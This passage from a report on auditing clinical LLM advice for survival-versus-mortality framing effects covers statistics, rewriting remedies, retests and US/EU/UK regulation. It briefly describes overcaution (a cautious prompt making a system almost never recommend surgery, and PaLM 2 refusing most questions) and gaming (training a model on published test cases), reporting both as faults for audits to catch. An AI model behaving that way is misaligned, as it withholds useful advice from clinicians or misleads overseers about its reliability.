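The formulas above assume that each pair comes from a different case. Five runs or paraphrases of one case provide less information than five different cases, because they share the same patient, treatments and figures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six paraphrases of each test question and treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit.

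If the auditor had run all 200 original pairs five times and treated the results as 1,000 independent pairs, the interval would extend about 3 points on either side of the net shift. That is too narrow or too wide depending on what the auditor wants to learn.

| Question | Correct distance to either end of the interval |
|---|---|
| How large is the shift in these 200 cases? | 1.5 points |
| How large is the shift in similar cases that the audit did not include? | 6.0 points |

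These figures assume that the 6% same-wording disagreement always involves a change to or from "yes". The interval for these 200 cases reflects only random variation in the replies, while the interval for similar cases is wider because it also reflects the chance that another set of patients would have shown a larger or smaller shift. A hospital needs the wider interval because its future patients will not be the ones in the test. NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed test and its accuracy on similar questions in general.

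Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found errors of the same size in real data. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Treating all the runs as independent typically made the interval half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

The auditor can get the right interval for new cases by resampling whole cases, a form of bootstrap:

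1. Draw 200 cases at random from the 200 in the audit, returning each one after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Include every paraphrase and repeat of each case drawn.
3. Calculate the net shift for this new set.
4. Repeat the process 5,000 times.
5. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 5,000 results as the ends of the 95% interval.

Zhang and colleagues used this method with their 240 scenarios, keeping all the probability levels and models for each scenario together. The free Python library *evalci* (2026) can also resample whole groups. By contrast, Chandramouli and Gernand treat each run as independent when calculating their intervals. They note that their results may not hold beyond the four scenarios they tested, however many times they ran each one.

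Repeats are still useful for measuring same-wording disagreement, but they may not make the estimate of the net shift much more precise. In the invented audit, even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval only from ±6.7 points to ±5.8, while doubling the number of cases would narrow it to ±4.7.

How much repeats help depends on what is being compared. Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repeats would typically narrow the interval for one model's score by at most 14%, because the problems varied so much in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. Random variation in the answers was then usually the larger source of uncertainty, so repeats helped more. Wang's result is more relevant to a framing audit, which also compares two answers to the same case. But the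 share of uncertainty that comes from random variation depends on the system, and a pilot with two or three runs per text can measure it.

### Checking that the system responds to the facts

The controls described earlier, in which surgery becomes clearly worse or clearly better, help the auditor detect a system that seems steady only because it ignores the outcome figures. To measure the system's response to the facts, the auditor subtracts the share of "yes" answers in the worse-surgery controls from the share in the better-surgery controls. If the repaired system recommends surgery in 14 of 200 worse-surgery controls (7%) and 182 of 200 better-surgery controls (91%), its response is 84 percentage points. A system that ignored the figures would score near zero.

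The auditor should set a minimum response before the test, perhaps 50 points, and require the whole confidence interval to lie above it. The auditor should calculate the response separately for each wording. A system's response might be 84 points when the controls describe survivors but only 40 when they describe deaths, which would mean it uses mortality figures less well.

A similar check can find faults in the audit itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested whether methods for running language models more cheaply made their answers worse. Two of the methods were already known to reduce quality, and the ratings showed a loss for both. Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from the same unmodified model, so the true difference had to be zero. The measured difference was −0.05 on a seven-point scale, with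 an interval from −0.18 to 0.08. During development, another comparison with a true difference of zero had revealed two software defects.

An auditor can compare the system's first and second replies to identical text. The share of "yes" answers should be about the same in both rounds. If it clearly rises or falls, a software update or a change in scoring may have affected the results. When Singh changed only the rule a program used to extract answers from one model's output, the model's measured accuracy on math problems rose from 23% to 57%.

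### Interpreting the results together

A system should pass only if its net shifts for "yes" and "no" are within the margin, its category change is close to its same-wording disagreement, and it responds to the controls. The auditor needs to decide in advance how far category change may exceed same-wording disagreement, and should calculate an interval for the measured excess by resampling cases.

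| Pattern | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both net shifts are within the margin, category change is close to same-wording disagreement, and the system responds to the controls | Any framing effect is small | Pass |
| The interval for a net shift excludes zero but lies inside the margin, and the other results are good | Wording has a real but acceptable effect | Pass |
| The interval for a net shift lies wholly outside the margin | Wording has an unacceptably large effect | Fail |
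| The interval for a net shift crosses the edge of the margin | The shift may or may not be acceptable | No pass; test more cases or fix the system |
| The net shift for "yes" is within the margin, but the one for "no" is too large | Wording turns "uncertain" into "no", or the reverse | Fail |
| Both net shifts are within the margin, but category change far exceeds same-wording disagreement | Changes in opposite directions cancel | Fail; examine each group of cases |
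| Category change and same-wording disagreement are both high | The advice is unstable even when the wording stays the same | Fail for instability |
| The advice hardly changes with wording or with the facts | The system ignores the outcome figures | Fail |

The auditor should apply the table to each type of decision separately, because an overall average can hide a problem in one type. For example, if 150 pairs about drugs show no shift and 50 about surgery show a 16-point shift, the overall shift is only 4 points. Kaplan found a similar problem when testing whether new training had changed a model's behavior. The overall score across seven traits stayed the same, although two of them had clearly changed.

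The result also applies only to the settings the auditor tested. In the same study, Kaplan trained a reasoning model on partly harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the answers became steadily worse as that share increased. The experiment did not involve framing, but it shows that a reasoning setting can hide a fault. If a hospital's product lets users shorten or turn off reasoning, each setting needs to pass separately.

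## Reducing the shift and testing again

When a system fails the audit, its developer can change the text that reaches the model, the instructions the model receives or the way the product uses its answers. Changing the text has the best evidence for survival and mortality wording. Before the model gives advice, software rewrites each outcome figure to include both survivors and deaths. But a mistake in the rewriting can make the advice consistently wrong, and some other remedies can make a system ignore the facts of the case, so a retest has to check for both problems.

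### How to write a two-sided statement

Researchers call this step probability canonicalization. The software does four things:

1. It finds every claim in the input about the chance of an outcome.
2. It extracts the event, time horizon, denominator and figure from each claim.
3. It subtracts the figure from the whole group to get the complement.
4. It replaces the original claim with a sentence that gives both numbers, then sends the text to the model.

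The mortality version of the 1982 lung cancer case lists 10, 32 and 66 deaths per 100 surgery patients.

| Time | Figure in the text | Complement |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 10 dead | 100 − 10 = 90 alive |
| At one year | 32 dead | 100 − 32 = 68 alive |
| At five years | 66 dead | 100 − 66 = 34 alive |

The model would then receive this text: "Of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 were alive after treatment and 10 had died. At one year, 68 were alive and 32 had died in total. At five years, 34 were alive and 66 had died in total." The survival version of the case produces the same three sentences.

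The numbers for each date add up to 100, so the new text also clears up the running totals that confused many readers of the original. The software can make the same mistake as those readers. If it treats the 32 as new deaths, it will report 42 deaths and 58 survivors at one year. A simple check for totals above 100 would catch the error at five years, when the count reaches 108 deaths, but would miss it if the case stopped at one year.

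### The experiment on two-sided statements

Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy on the 32 scenarios of their conversational experiment, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each condition produced 1,152 matched pairs of answers. For comparison, they left the case unchanged but first instructed the model to identify both probabilities, base its advice on them rather than on the positive or negative phrasing, and state any missing information.

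| Condition | Category change | Direct reversal | Increase in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.2% | 0.5% | 0.36 |
| Instruction | 22.8% | 1.6% | 0.15 |
| Two-sided statement | 6.7% | 0.3% | −0.01 |

Two-sided statements cut category changes by 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 24.1 to 30.8), and the instruction cut them by 11.4 points (7.6 to 15.2). Direct reversals rose from 6 pairs to 18 with the instruction, but the team does not consider the increase reliable.

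Rewriting probably worked better because it removed the difference between the two versions. The instruction left the original wording in place, so the wording could still affect the model's answer. With rewriting, a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure became the same sentence, so the model received identical text both times. The remaining 6.7% is close to the 7.1% disagreement the team found when it repeated a prompt without any remedy.

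The answer format may also have limited the instruction's effect. It put the recommendation before the explanation, so a conversational model could not write out the probabilities first. The instruction might help more in a product that lets the model reason before it answers.

Any correct rewriting would make the two versions match, but the experiment did not test how often software rewrites correctly. Templates supplied the figures, so the software did not have to find them in a surgeon's letter. Only eight of the 32 scenarios concerned healthcare. The team also measured whether the advice was consistent, not whether it was correct, and most scenarios included too little information about the person's preferences to have one correct answer.

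A two-sided statement can still influence the advice. In experiments with people, two-sided statements sometimes had the same effect as survival wording and sometimes the same effect as mortality wording. A sentence that always mentions survivors first could push every answer in the same direction, and comparing matched pairs would not reveal this. An auditor can check by running the cases again with deaths first.

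The product should also show the two-sided statement beside its advice. Otherwise, the model could give consistent advice while the display still influenced the clinician.

### Where rewriting fails

Subtraction gives the right answer only when the two outcomes cover the whole group and the software has identified that group correctly. The following examples are invented.

| Source text | Faulty rewriting | Correct treatment |
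|---|---|---|
| Of the 20 patients with complications, 10% died | Of 100 patients, 90 survived and 10 died | Of 20 patients with complications, 18 survived and 2 died |
| Of 100 patients, 20 died during the two-year study, and 40 left it early | 80 were alive at two years | Use the survival curve's estimate |
| Within five years, 20% died of the cancer | 80% were alive at five years | Add deaths from other causes before subtracting |
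| The drug cuts deaths by a third | Two-thirds of patients survive | Leave the claim unchanged and ask for the baseline risk |

#### Misread figures

A misread figure can produce the same wrong statement under both wordings. The system would then pass the test for framing effects while giving advice about the wrong death rate. The auditor should save the rewritten text and have a clinician compare a sample of it with the source.

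#### Incomplete follow-up

Suppose 10 of the 100 patients in the two-year study die in the first year, and 40 leave the study alive at the end of that year. Another 10 of the remaining 50 die in the second year. The study has recorded 20 deaths, but nobody knows how many of the 40 who left were alive at two years.

The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, multiplies the survival rates for the two years. This gives 90/100 × 40/50, or 72%, assuming that the patients who left had the same risk as those who stayed. The software can subtract 72% from 100% to estimate that 28% died, but it must not subtract the 20 recorded deaths from 100 to estimate survival.

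#### Competing causes of death

If 20 of 100 patients die of the cancer and 15 die of other causes, 65 are alive. "20 died of the cancer" can be restated as "80 did not die of the cancer", but not as "80 survived", because the 80 include the 15 who died of other causes. A better statement gives the number alive, the deaths from the cancer and the deaths from other causes. The same error occurs when software shortens a source's "cancer-specific survival" to "survival".

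#### Relative risks without a baseline

When deaths fall by a third from 6% to 4%, survival rises from 94% to 96%, a relative increase of about 2%. When they fall by a third from 60% to 40%, survival rises from 40% to 60%, a relative increase of 50%. So the software cannot convert a relative reduction in deaths into a statement about survival without the starting risk.

If any of the four facts is missing, the software should leave the claim unchanged and show the clinician which ones are needed. The auditor should report how often this happens, because wording can still affect the advice in those cases.

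### Warnings, examples and reasoning

Adding a warning to the prompt is much easier than building rewriting software, but warnings have had modest effects. Wang and Redelmeier (2025), in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, gave a GPT model ten clinical cases with and without a reminder to keep cognitive biases in mind. The reminder made replies 50% longer and discussion of biases more than 100 times as frequent, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and no bias disappeared.

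Most of the biases the model mentioned were the wrong ones. Glover's *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans* reports that 5% of replies named the correct bias. Anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on an early piece of information, appeared in 16%, although it was irrelevant to all ten cases. A clinician could easily mistake a reply that names an irrelevant bias for careful reasoning.

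Worked examples have sometimes worked better than warnings. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, built BiasMedQA from 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added to each question a sentence favoring a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues would choose it. They then tried warning the models about the bias, showing them an example of a biased answer, and showing them a pair of examples with one biased and one correct answer.

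The warning raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points in every model except PMC Llama 13B. GPT-4 did best with the pair of examples, reaching 75.2%, slightly above its 72.7% on the original questions. The same examples lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy by 4.1 points, and PaLM 2 refused to answer 99.5% of the questions that included them. These models are now old, but the refusals show why an auditor should count unusable replies after applying a fix.

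Sample cases also reduced bias more than warnings did in the 2025 study *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases*, which tested newer models on BiasMedQA. In Llama-3.3-70B, sample cases cut the odds of a biased answer by 90%, compared with 40% for an instruction to avoid bias. In Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 75% and 40%. Reasoning improved both models' overall performance but made Llama more vulnerable to some biases, including the influence of a recent similar patient.

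These results may not carry over to survival and mortality wording. The sentences added in BiasMedQA are misleading, so a model does well by ignoring them. In a framing test, the model has to use the outcome figure and ignore only its wording. A developer could show the model a matched pair with the same advice for both versions, but none of these studies tested such examples.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested prompts in conversations where a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three rounds. This insistence lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 to 39 percentage points.

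| What the prompt told the model to do | Change in accuracy with the biased patient, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Look for bias in what the patient says | −2.5 to +7.8 |
| Consider all relevant medical aspects | +2.5 to +5.5 |
| Separate objective facts from subjective statements | −7.0 to +2.5 |

Only the prompt that asked the models to consider everything helped all six. Reducing the random variation in their answers did not help, and it lowered one small model's accuracy by 13.3 points.

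The team also had a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read each conversation and make the diagnosis. This raised accuracy with the biased patient by 10 to 39 points in five models, but much of the gain came from using a better diagnostician, since accuracy also rose with the unbiased patient. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose by 2.9 points with the unbiased patient and fell by 1.0 with the biased one, so the gap grew from 8.5 to 12.4 points. A remedy can therefore raise a system's average accuracy without making it less sensitive to presentation.

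In small open models, prompts meant to reduce framing effects can make them worse. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied the values, time frame or vividness emphasized in moral, legal, workplace and family dilemmas and in medical triage cases. Telling the models to judge objectively increased the number of changed decisions, as did asking them to reason before deciding. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model's internal calculations, reduced changes from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral-7B. A hospital cannot use this method on a commercial model whose internals it cannot access. The study did not test survival and mortality wording. Also, emphasizing a treatment's short-term effects may be a legitimate reason for a different answer.

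### Asking under both wordings

A product could check each case for a shift instead of preventing one. It would send the model the survival and mortality versions of the case in separate sessions and compare the advice. If the answers differed, it would show the clinician both, with a note that the recommendation depended on the wording.

The closest published test concerns social stereotypes. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) had models answer a question, reword it with the opposite slant, write guidelines for answering both versions fairly and then revise the first answer. Across eight models, this reduced the difference in bias between positive and negative questions by 92% on one benchmark. Other prompts often lowered the average bias but left much of that difference. The method takes four model calls per question. It gives the user only the revised answer, so the test does not show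 how clinicians would respond to a warning about disagreement. A search in early December 2026 found no test of such warnings.

Random variation would also trigger some of the warnings. In the invented audit, advice changed in 25% of matched pairs, so a clinician would see a warning in one case out of four. Replies to identical text disagreed 6% of the time, so about a quarter of those warnings would appear even if wording had no effect. Clinicians who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

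The comparison can miss real shifts too. For the system that recommended surgery in 80% of runs under survival wording and 60% under mortality wording, one reply under each wording would match 56% of the time. Asking several times under each wording would detect the shift more reliably but would cost more. Matching answers can also both be wrong.

### When consistency comes from ignoring the case

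A fix can remove the framing effect by making the system give everyone the same answer. One reasoning model in *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* showed less of several biases but hardly varied its recommendations. A developer could cause the same problem with a prompt that makes the model answer "it depends on the patient" whenever a case mentions deaths.

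Suppose the developer in the invented audit tries two fixes, and the auditor also runs the controls in which surgery is clearly worse or clearly better.

| Measure | Before the fix | Two-sided statements | Prompt demanding caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net shift for "yes" | 13 points | 1 point | 0 points |
| Category change | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| "Yes" when surgery is clearly worse | 8% | 7% | 1% |
| "Yes" when surgery is clearly better | 90% | 91% | 6% |
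| Response to the facts | 82 points | 84 points | 5 points |

The cautious prompt produces the smallest framing shift, but with it the system is useless for this decision because it almost never recommends surgery, even when surgery is clearly better. This problem is visible only in the controls, where the probabilities change.

Extreme controls can miss a system that responds to large differences but not to smaller ones, so the auditor should also change the figures in smaller steps. In the pancreatic cyst case, five-year survival after surgery could be 64%, 69%, 74%, 79% and 84%, with everything else the same. The share of "yes" answers should generally rise across the series. If it stays flat and then jumps at the end, the system may not be responding to differences that matter to patients.

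Reasoning does not necessarily make a model rigid. Alaa, Bernardo and colleagues (2026) tested models from five families on medical questions designed to trigger a familiar answer where it no longer fits, and found that strong reasoning models avoided this mistake. An auditor should test each system for this rigidity instead of assuming that reasoning causes or prevents it.

### The retest

The retest needs new cases because the developer may have adjusted the system to the old ones. Templates can produce new cases quickly. Yun and colleagues extracted a treatment and a condition from each of 368 medical reviews and inserted them into matched positive and negative templates, producing 11,776 questions. An auditor could do the same with recent trials or registry reports, then have clinicians check each pair of questions.

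If the fix rewrites outcome figures, the new test cases should also phrase those figures in new ways. Software designed for "10 of 100 patients died" may fail on "periop mortality 10%". The auditor should include abbreviations, tables, incomplete follow-up and relative risks, and should score the rewriting separately from the advice.

The auditor should run the old and repaired versions on the same new cases. If only the repaired version were run on them, a smaller shift might mean that the new cases were easier. The equivalence margin must stay the same, and the auditor should report every attempt. If the test uses a 95% interval, a system whose true shift is exactly at the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing one test by luck. If the developer makes five ineffective changes to such a system and tests each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%.

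Accuracy should be tested separately, on cases where specialists agree on the best treatment. *FramingQA*, which tested nine open models, found that high accuracy on each version of a question did not guarantee consistent answers across versions. Suppose a system is right in 90% of 200 cases under each wording. If it gets the same 20 cases wrong both times, its advice may never change. If it gets 20 cases wrong under survival wording and a different 20 wrong under mortality wording, its advice changes in 40 cases, or 20%.

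Before the retest, the auditor should set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. The auditor should then compare the original and repaired versions of the system case by case. The repaired version should fail if it gets more of the agreed cases wrong than this limit allows, even if it is more consistent.

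## What regulators could require

None of the main US or EU rules on clinical decision support specifically requires a test for framing effects. Several call for broader evidence about risk, performance or usability, so a regulator could add a framing test without creating a new review system. Some of the rules are binding now, one set takes effect for medical devices in 2028, and others are only advice or proposals.

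### When US law treats decision support as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
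2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance dated January 29, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version had argued it added conditions with no basis in the statute. The new guidance includes the following examples.

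| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Lists treatment options for heart failure, using the patient's disease stage and clinical guidelines | Not a device if it also meets the fourth condition |
| Estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help plan care | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care | A device under FDA oversight |
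| Gives recommendations to patients or caregivers | A device, subject to the FDA's other digital health policies |

The lung transplant software produces the kind of figure that a framing audit examines. Its screen could show "10% die within 90 days" or "90% survive", and the guidance gives no advice on which to use. A product can therefore show clinicians survival or mortality figures without the FDA reviewing their wording.

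The FDA considers software that gives a single, specific treatment recommendation to fail the third condition, but it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the pancreatic cyst case, surgery and monitoring are both reasonable, so software that recommended only surgery would apparently remain under FDA oversight. Software that listed both options might be exempt.

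The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the software's data, methods and validation results in plain language and telling the clinician about missing information. Some developers may also need to do usability testing. The agency cites automation bias as one reason for this approach. The recommended descriptions would reveal a framing effect only if they included the results of a framing test. A framing effect would not by itself make exempt software a device, because the condition depends on the software's intended purpose.

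The FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers seek FDA clearance, identifies one LLM product that the agency cleared in December 2025 for a narrow function under clinician supervision. Either way, very little of the LLM advice that clinicians read has been through device review.

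### What the FDA expects from AI devices

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on designing and maintaining AI-enabled devices and on what to include in marketing applications for them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The agency still planned to finalize it in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). A manufacturer could include results from framing tests in its performance evidence, but the draft does not require this.

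The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers planned updates. Such a plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them, as Knobbe Martens explains. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan could include a framing retest for each model update, but it is optional and the guidance is nonbinding.

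Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. These reports are unlikely to reveal framing effects, so repeating the matched-pair test after the product goes on sale is a more reliable way to find them.

The FDA considered a broader approach in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a policy change. According to Innolitics, the paper describes ten testing areas. One is robustness, which includes repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered inputs and long conversations. Matched-pair tests would fit there. Another area, communication, includes automation bias and could cover tests of how the screen presents outcome figures.

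Some of the paper's other ideas match the audit described earlier. Manufacturers would test the final product instead of the underlying model alone, and would set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong answer could be. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, so its eventual guidance could be quite different.

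### Disclosure in certified health record software

A separate US rule, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), covers decision support in federally certified health record software. *Decision support interventions* (2025), from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), sets out the rule as of May 2025. Certified software must support "source attributes", which are facts about how a tool works and how its developer built it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of its training and test data.

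ONC clarifies that developers must provide this information for any predictive tool they supply as part of a certified product. LLMs will probably count as predictive tools if certified developers supply them for decision support, according to the legal analysis *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, published by Mondaq.

Regulators could add framing results to the source attributes. This would cover some software that is not a medical device, but it would require only disclosure, so a developer could report a 20-point shift and keep selling the tool. It also would not cover a chatbot that a doctor opens separately from the health record. Developers should check the current version of the rule before relying on the 2025 text.

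### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Under the current Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs this assessment.

Three of the Act's articles are particularly relevant to framing:

- Article 9 requires developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and to test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.
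- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee, with attention to automation bias.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not mention framing effects. A developer could still record advice that changes with wording as a risk under Article 9, test how the display affects clinicians under Article 14, and report matched-pair results as evidence of robustness under Article 15.

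These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The preamble lists "unpredictable model behaviour" and poor robustness among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Advice that changes with the wording could reasonably count as either.

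The duties may reach some products later or in a narrower form. A system on the market before August 2, 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The European Commission could clarify in guidance that replacing a product's LLM is a significant change. By August 2, 2027, it must specify where existing product law gives equal protection and can therefore limit the AI Act's requirements.

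A further proposal, which the Commission published on December 16, 2025 to simplify the rules on medical devices, would move these devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* summarizes the plan. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that device law would then become the main framework. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, called for further guidance within the current frameworks and argued that EU legislation needs stability. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

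The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale. Regulators who want framing tests before 2028 could ask for them under these duties.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 apply to decision support software that qualifies as a device, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. Stronger duties to monitor devices after sale took effect there in June 2025. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. A manufacturer could include a framing test in its risk analysis, clinical evidence or monitoring plan. The UK has been planning wider reforms, so manufacturers should confirm the current requirements with the MHRA.

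### Where a framing test could fit

| Rule | Legal status | Place for a framing test |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | Binding law, explained in nonbinding guidance | Usability testing and the description of how the developer validated the software |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Still a draft in October 2026 | Performance evidence |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Final but nonbinding | Retest after a model update |
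| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Neither guidance nor a policy proposal | Robustness tests before sale and repeat tests afterward |
| US health IT certification | Binding on certified products under the May 2025 text | Labeling, as an added source attribute |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Risk analysis, clinical evidence and post-market monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Apply to medical devices from August 2, 2028 | Risk analysis, usability testing and robustness evidence |
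| Great Britain's device regulations | Binding | Risk analysis, clinical evidence and post-market monitoring |

### A model requirement

A regulator could write a short requirement for any product that gives treatment advice and receives outcome figures as text:

1. **Test the intended decisions.** For each type of treatment decision in the product's intended use, the manufacturer tests the final product on matched pairs. The test includes identical repeats and controls in which the facts change.
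2. **Justify the margin.** Before the test, the manufacturer sets the largest acceptable net shift for each type of decision and gives clinical reasons for it. The product passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies within the margin.
3. **Disclose the results and wordings.** The label reports the number of cases, the shift and its interval, how often the advice changed, and which wordings the manufacturer did and did not test.
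4. **Retest after changes.** The manufacturer repeats the test on new cases whenever the model changes, and whenever a change to the instructions, document search or display could affect the result.

The regulator needs the power to reject a margin. Otherwise, a manufacturer could choose 30 points and pass with a product that changes its advice for many patients. This may be the hardest part to agree on. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) identifies sample sizes, statistical analysis and acceptance criteria as the difficult questions for the FDA's wider approach.

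The label should be specific enough for a hospital to tell whether the test resembles its own use of the product. For the repaired system in the invented audit, it could read:

> In 200 surgery cases, this product recommended surgery 1 percentage point more often with survival wording than with mortality wording (95% interval −2.9 to 4.9; limit 10). Its advice changed in 8% of matched pairs and 6% of identical repeats. The test used typed notes in English with exact figures per 100 patients. It did not cover abbreviations, relative risks or follow-up questions.

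A hospital whose surgeons type "periop mortality 10%" would know from this label that it needs a further test.

The retest rule is harder to apply when another company supplies the LLM, because that company may update the model without telling the manufacturer. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper raises this problem and suggests a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially share information, including commitments to give notice of updates. A regulator could require manufacturers either to use a fixed version of the model or to run a small set of matched pairs on a regular schedule. If those results changed, the manufacturer would have to run the full test.

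### Objections and replies

#### Cost

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The burden of a framing test would depend mainly on the margin and the number of decisions it covers.

If 25% of pairs change for one type of decision, a 10-point margin requires about 260 cases. With 50 queries per case, as in the pancreatic cyst example, the manufacturer would run 13,000 queries, which would cost $650 at an assumed five cents each. If two clinicians each spent 15 minutes checking every case, the review would take 130 hours. A 3-point margin would require about 2,920 cases and 1,460 hours of review.

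The queries are cheap, but the clinicians' time could be a problem for a small company whose product covers many decisions. Regulators could begin with serious or irreversible treatments and let companies share the cost of writing cases. Scoring could also cost less if clinicians didn't have to read every reply. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper leaves open the possibility of using an LLM as a judge if it is as independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer as a human expert must be.

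The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. Innolitics supports this because studies before sale can be too expensive for small companies, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is weaker for framing effects, which a matched-pair test can find before sale. Monitoring would help only if it included new matched pairs, because each real case is worded in only one way.

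#### Training to a public test

If regulators publish the test cases, a developer could train a model to answer them consistently without making its other advice more reliable. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) lists this kind of overfitting among the limitations of medical benchmarks, along with cases that do not represent clinical practice.

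Training a model to pass the audit would solve the problem if the model learned to treat "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" as the same fact in every case, but not if it learned only the published cases. To check for this, regulators could publish the method and some practice cases, then have an independent laboratory score the product on cases the developer has not seen. If changing the framing shifted the product's output by 1 point on the practice cases and 12 points on the hidden ones, that would suggest the improvement did not carry over.

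Running the hidden cases on a company's servers may expose them to the company, so the laboratory should replace the cases after each test or require the company not to keep them.

#### False assurance

The test covers a few wordings of a few decisions, while the product may receive almost any text. A pass therefore would not show that wording never affects the product's advice, though a hospital might take it that way. The FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing. The agency has also noted that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions, according to Medical Device Network.

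This is a good reason not to award a "framing-safe" certificate, but a weaker reason not to test, because a hospital without test results has even less information. A framing test can be useful without covering every possible input, since it looks for one known fault in decisions the manufacturer has named. The label can state the test's numerical results and limits, and the regulator should still require separate evidence of accuracy. For high-risk decisions, it could also require an experiment with clinicians.

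#### Tools outside device law

A requirement that applied only to medical devices would miss much of the software clinicians use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA's framework should not cover software outside the legal definition of a device. Developers might also redesign products to fall outside that definition, for example by listing several options instead of recommending one. That could be an improvement when no option is clearly better, but wording could still affect the order of the list or the description of each option.

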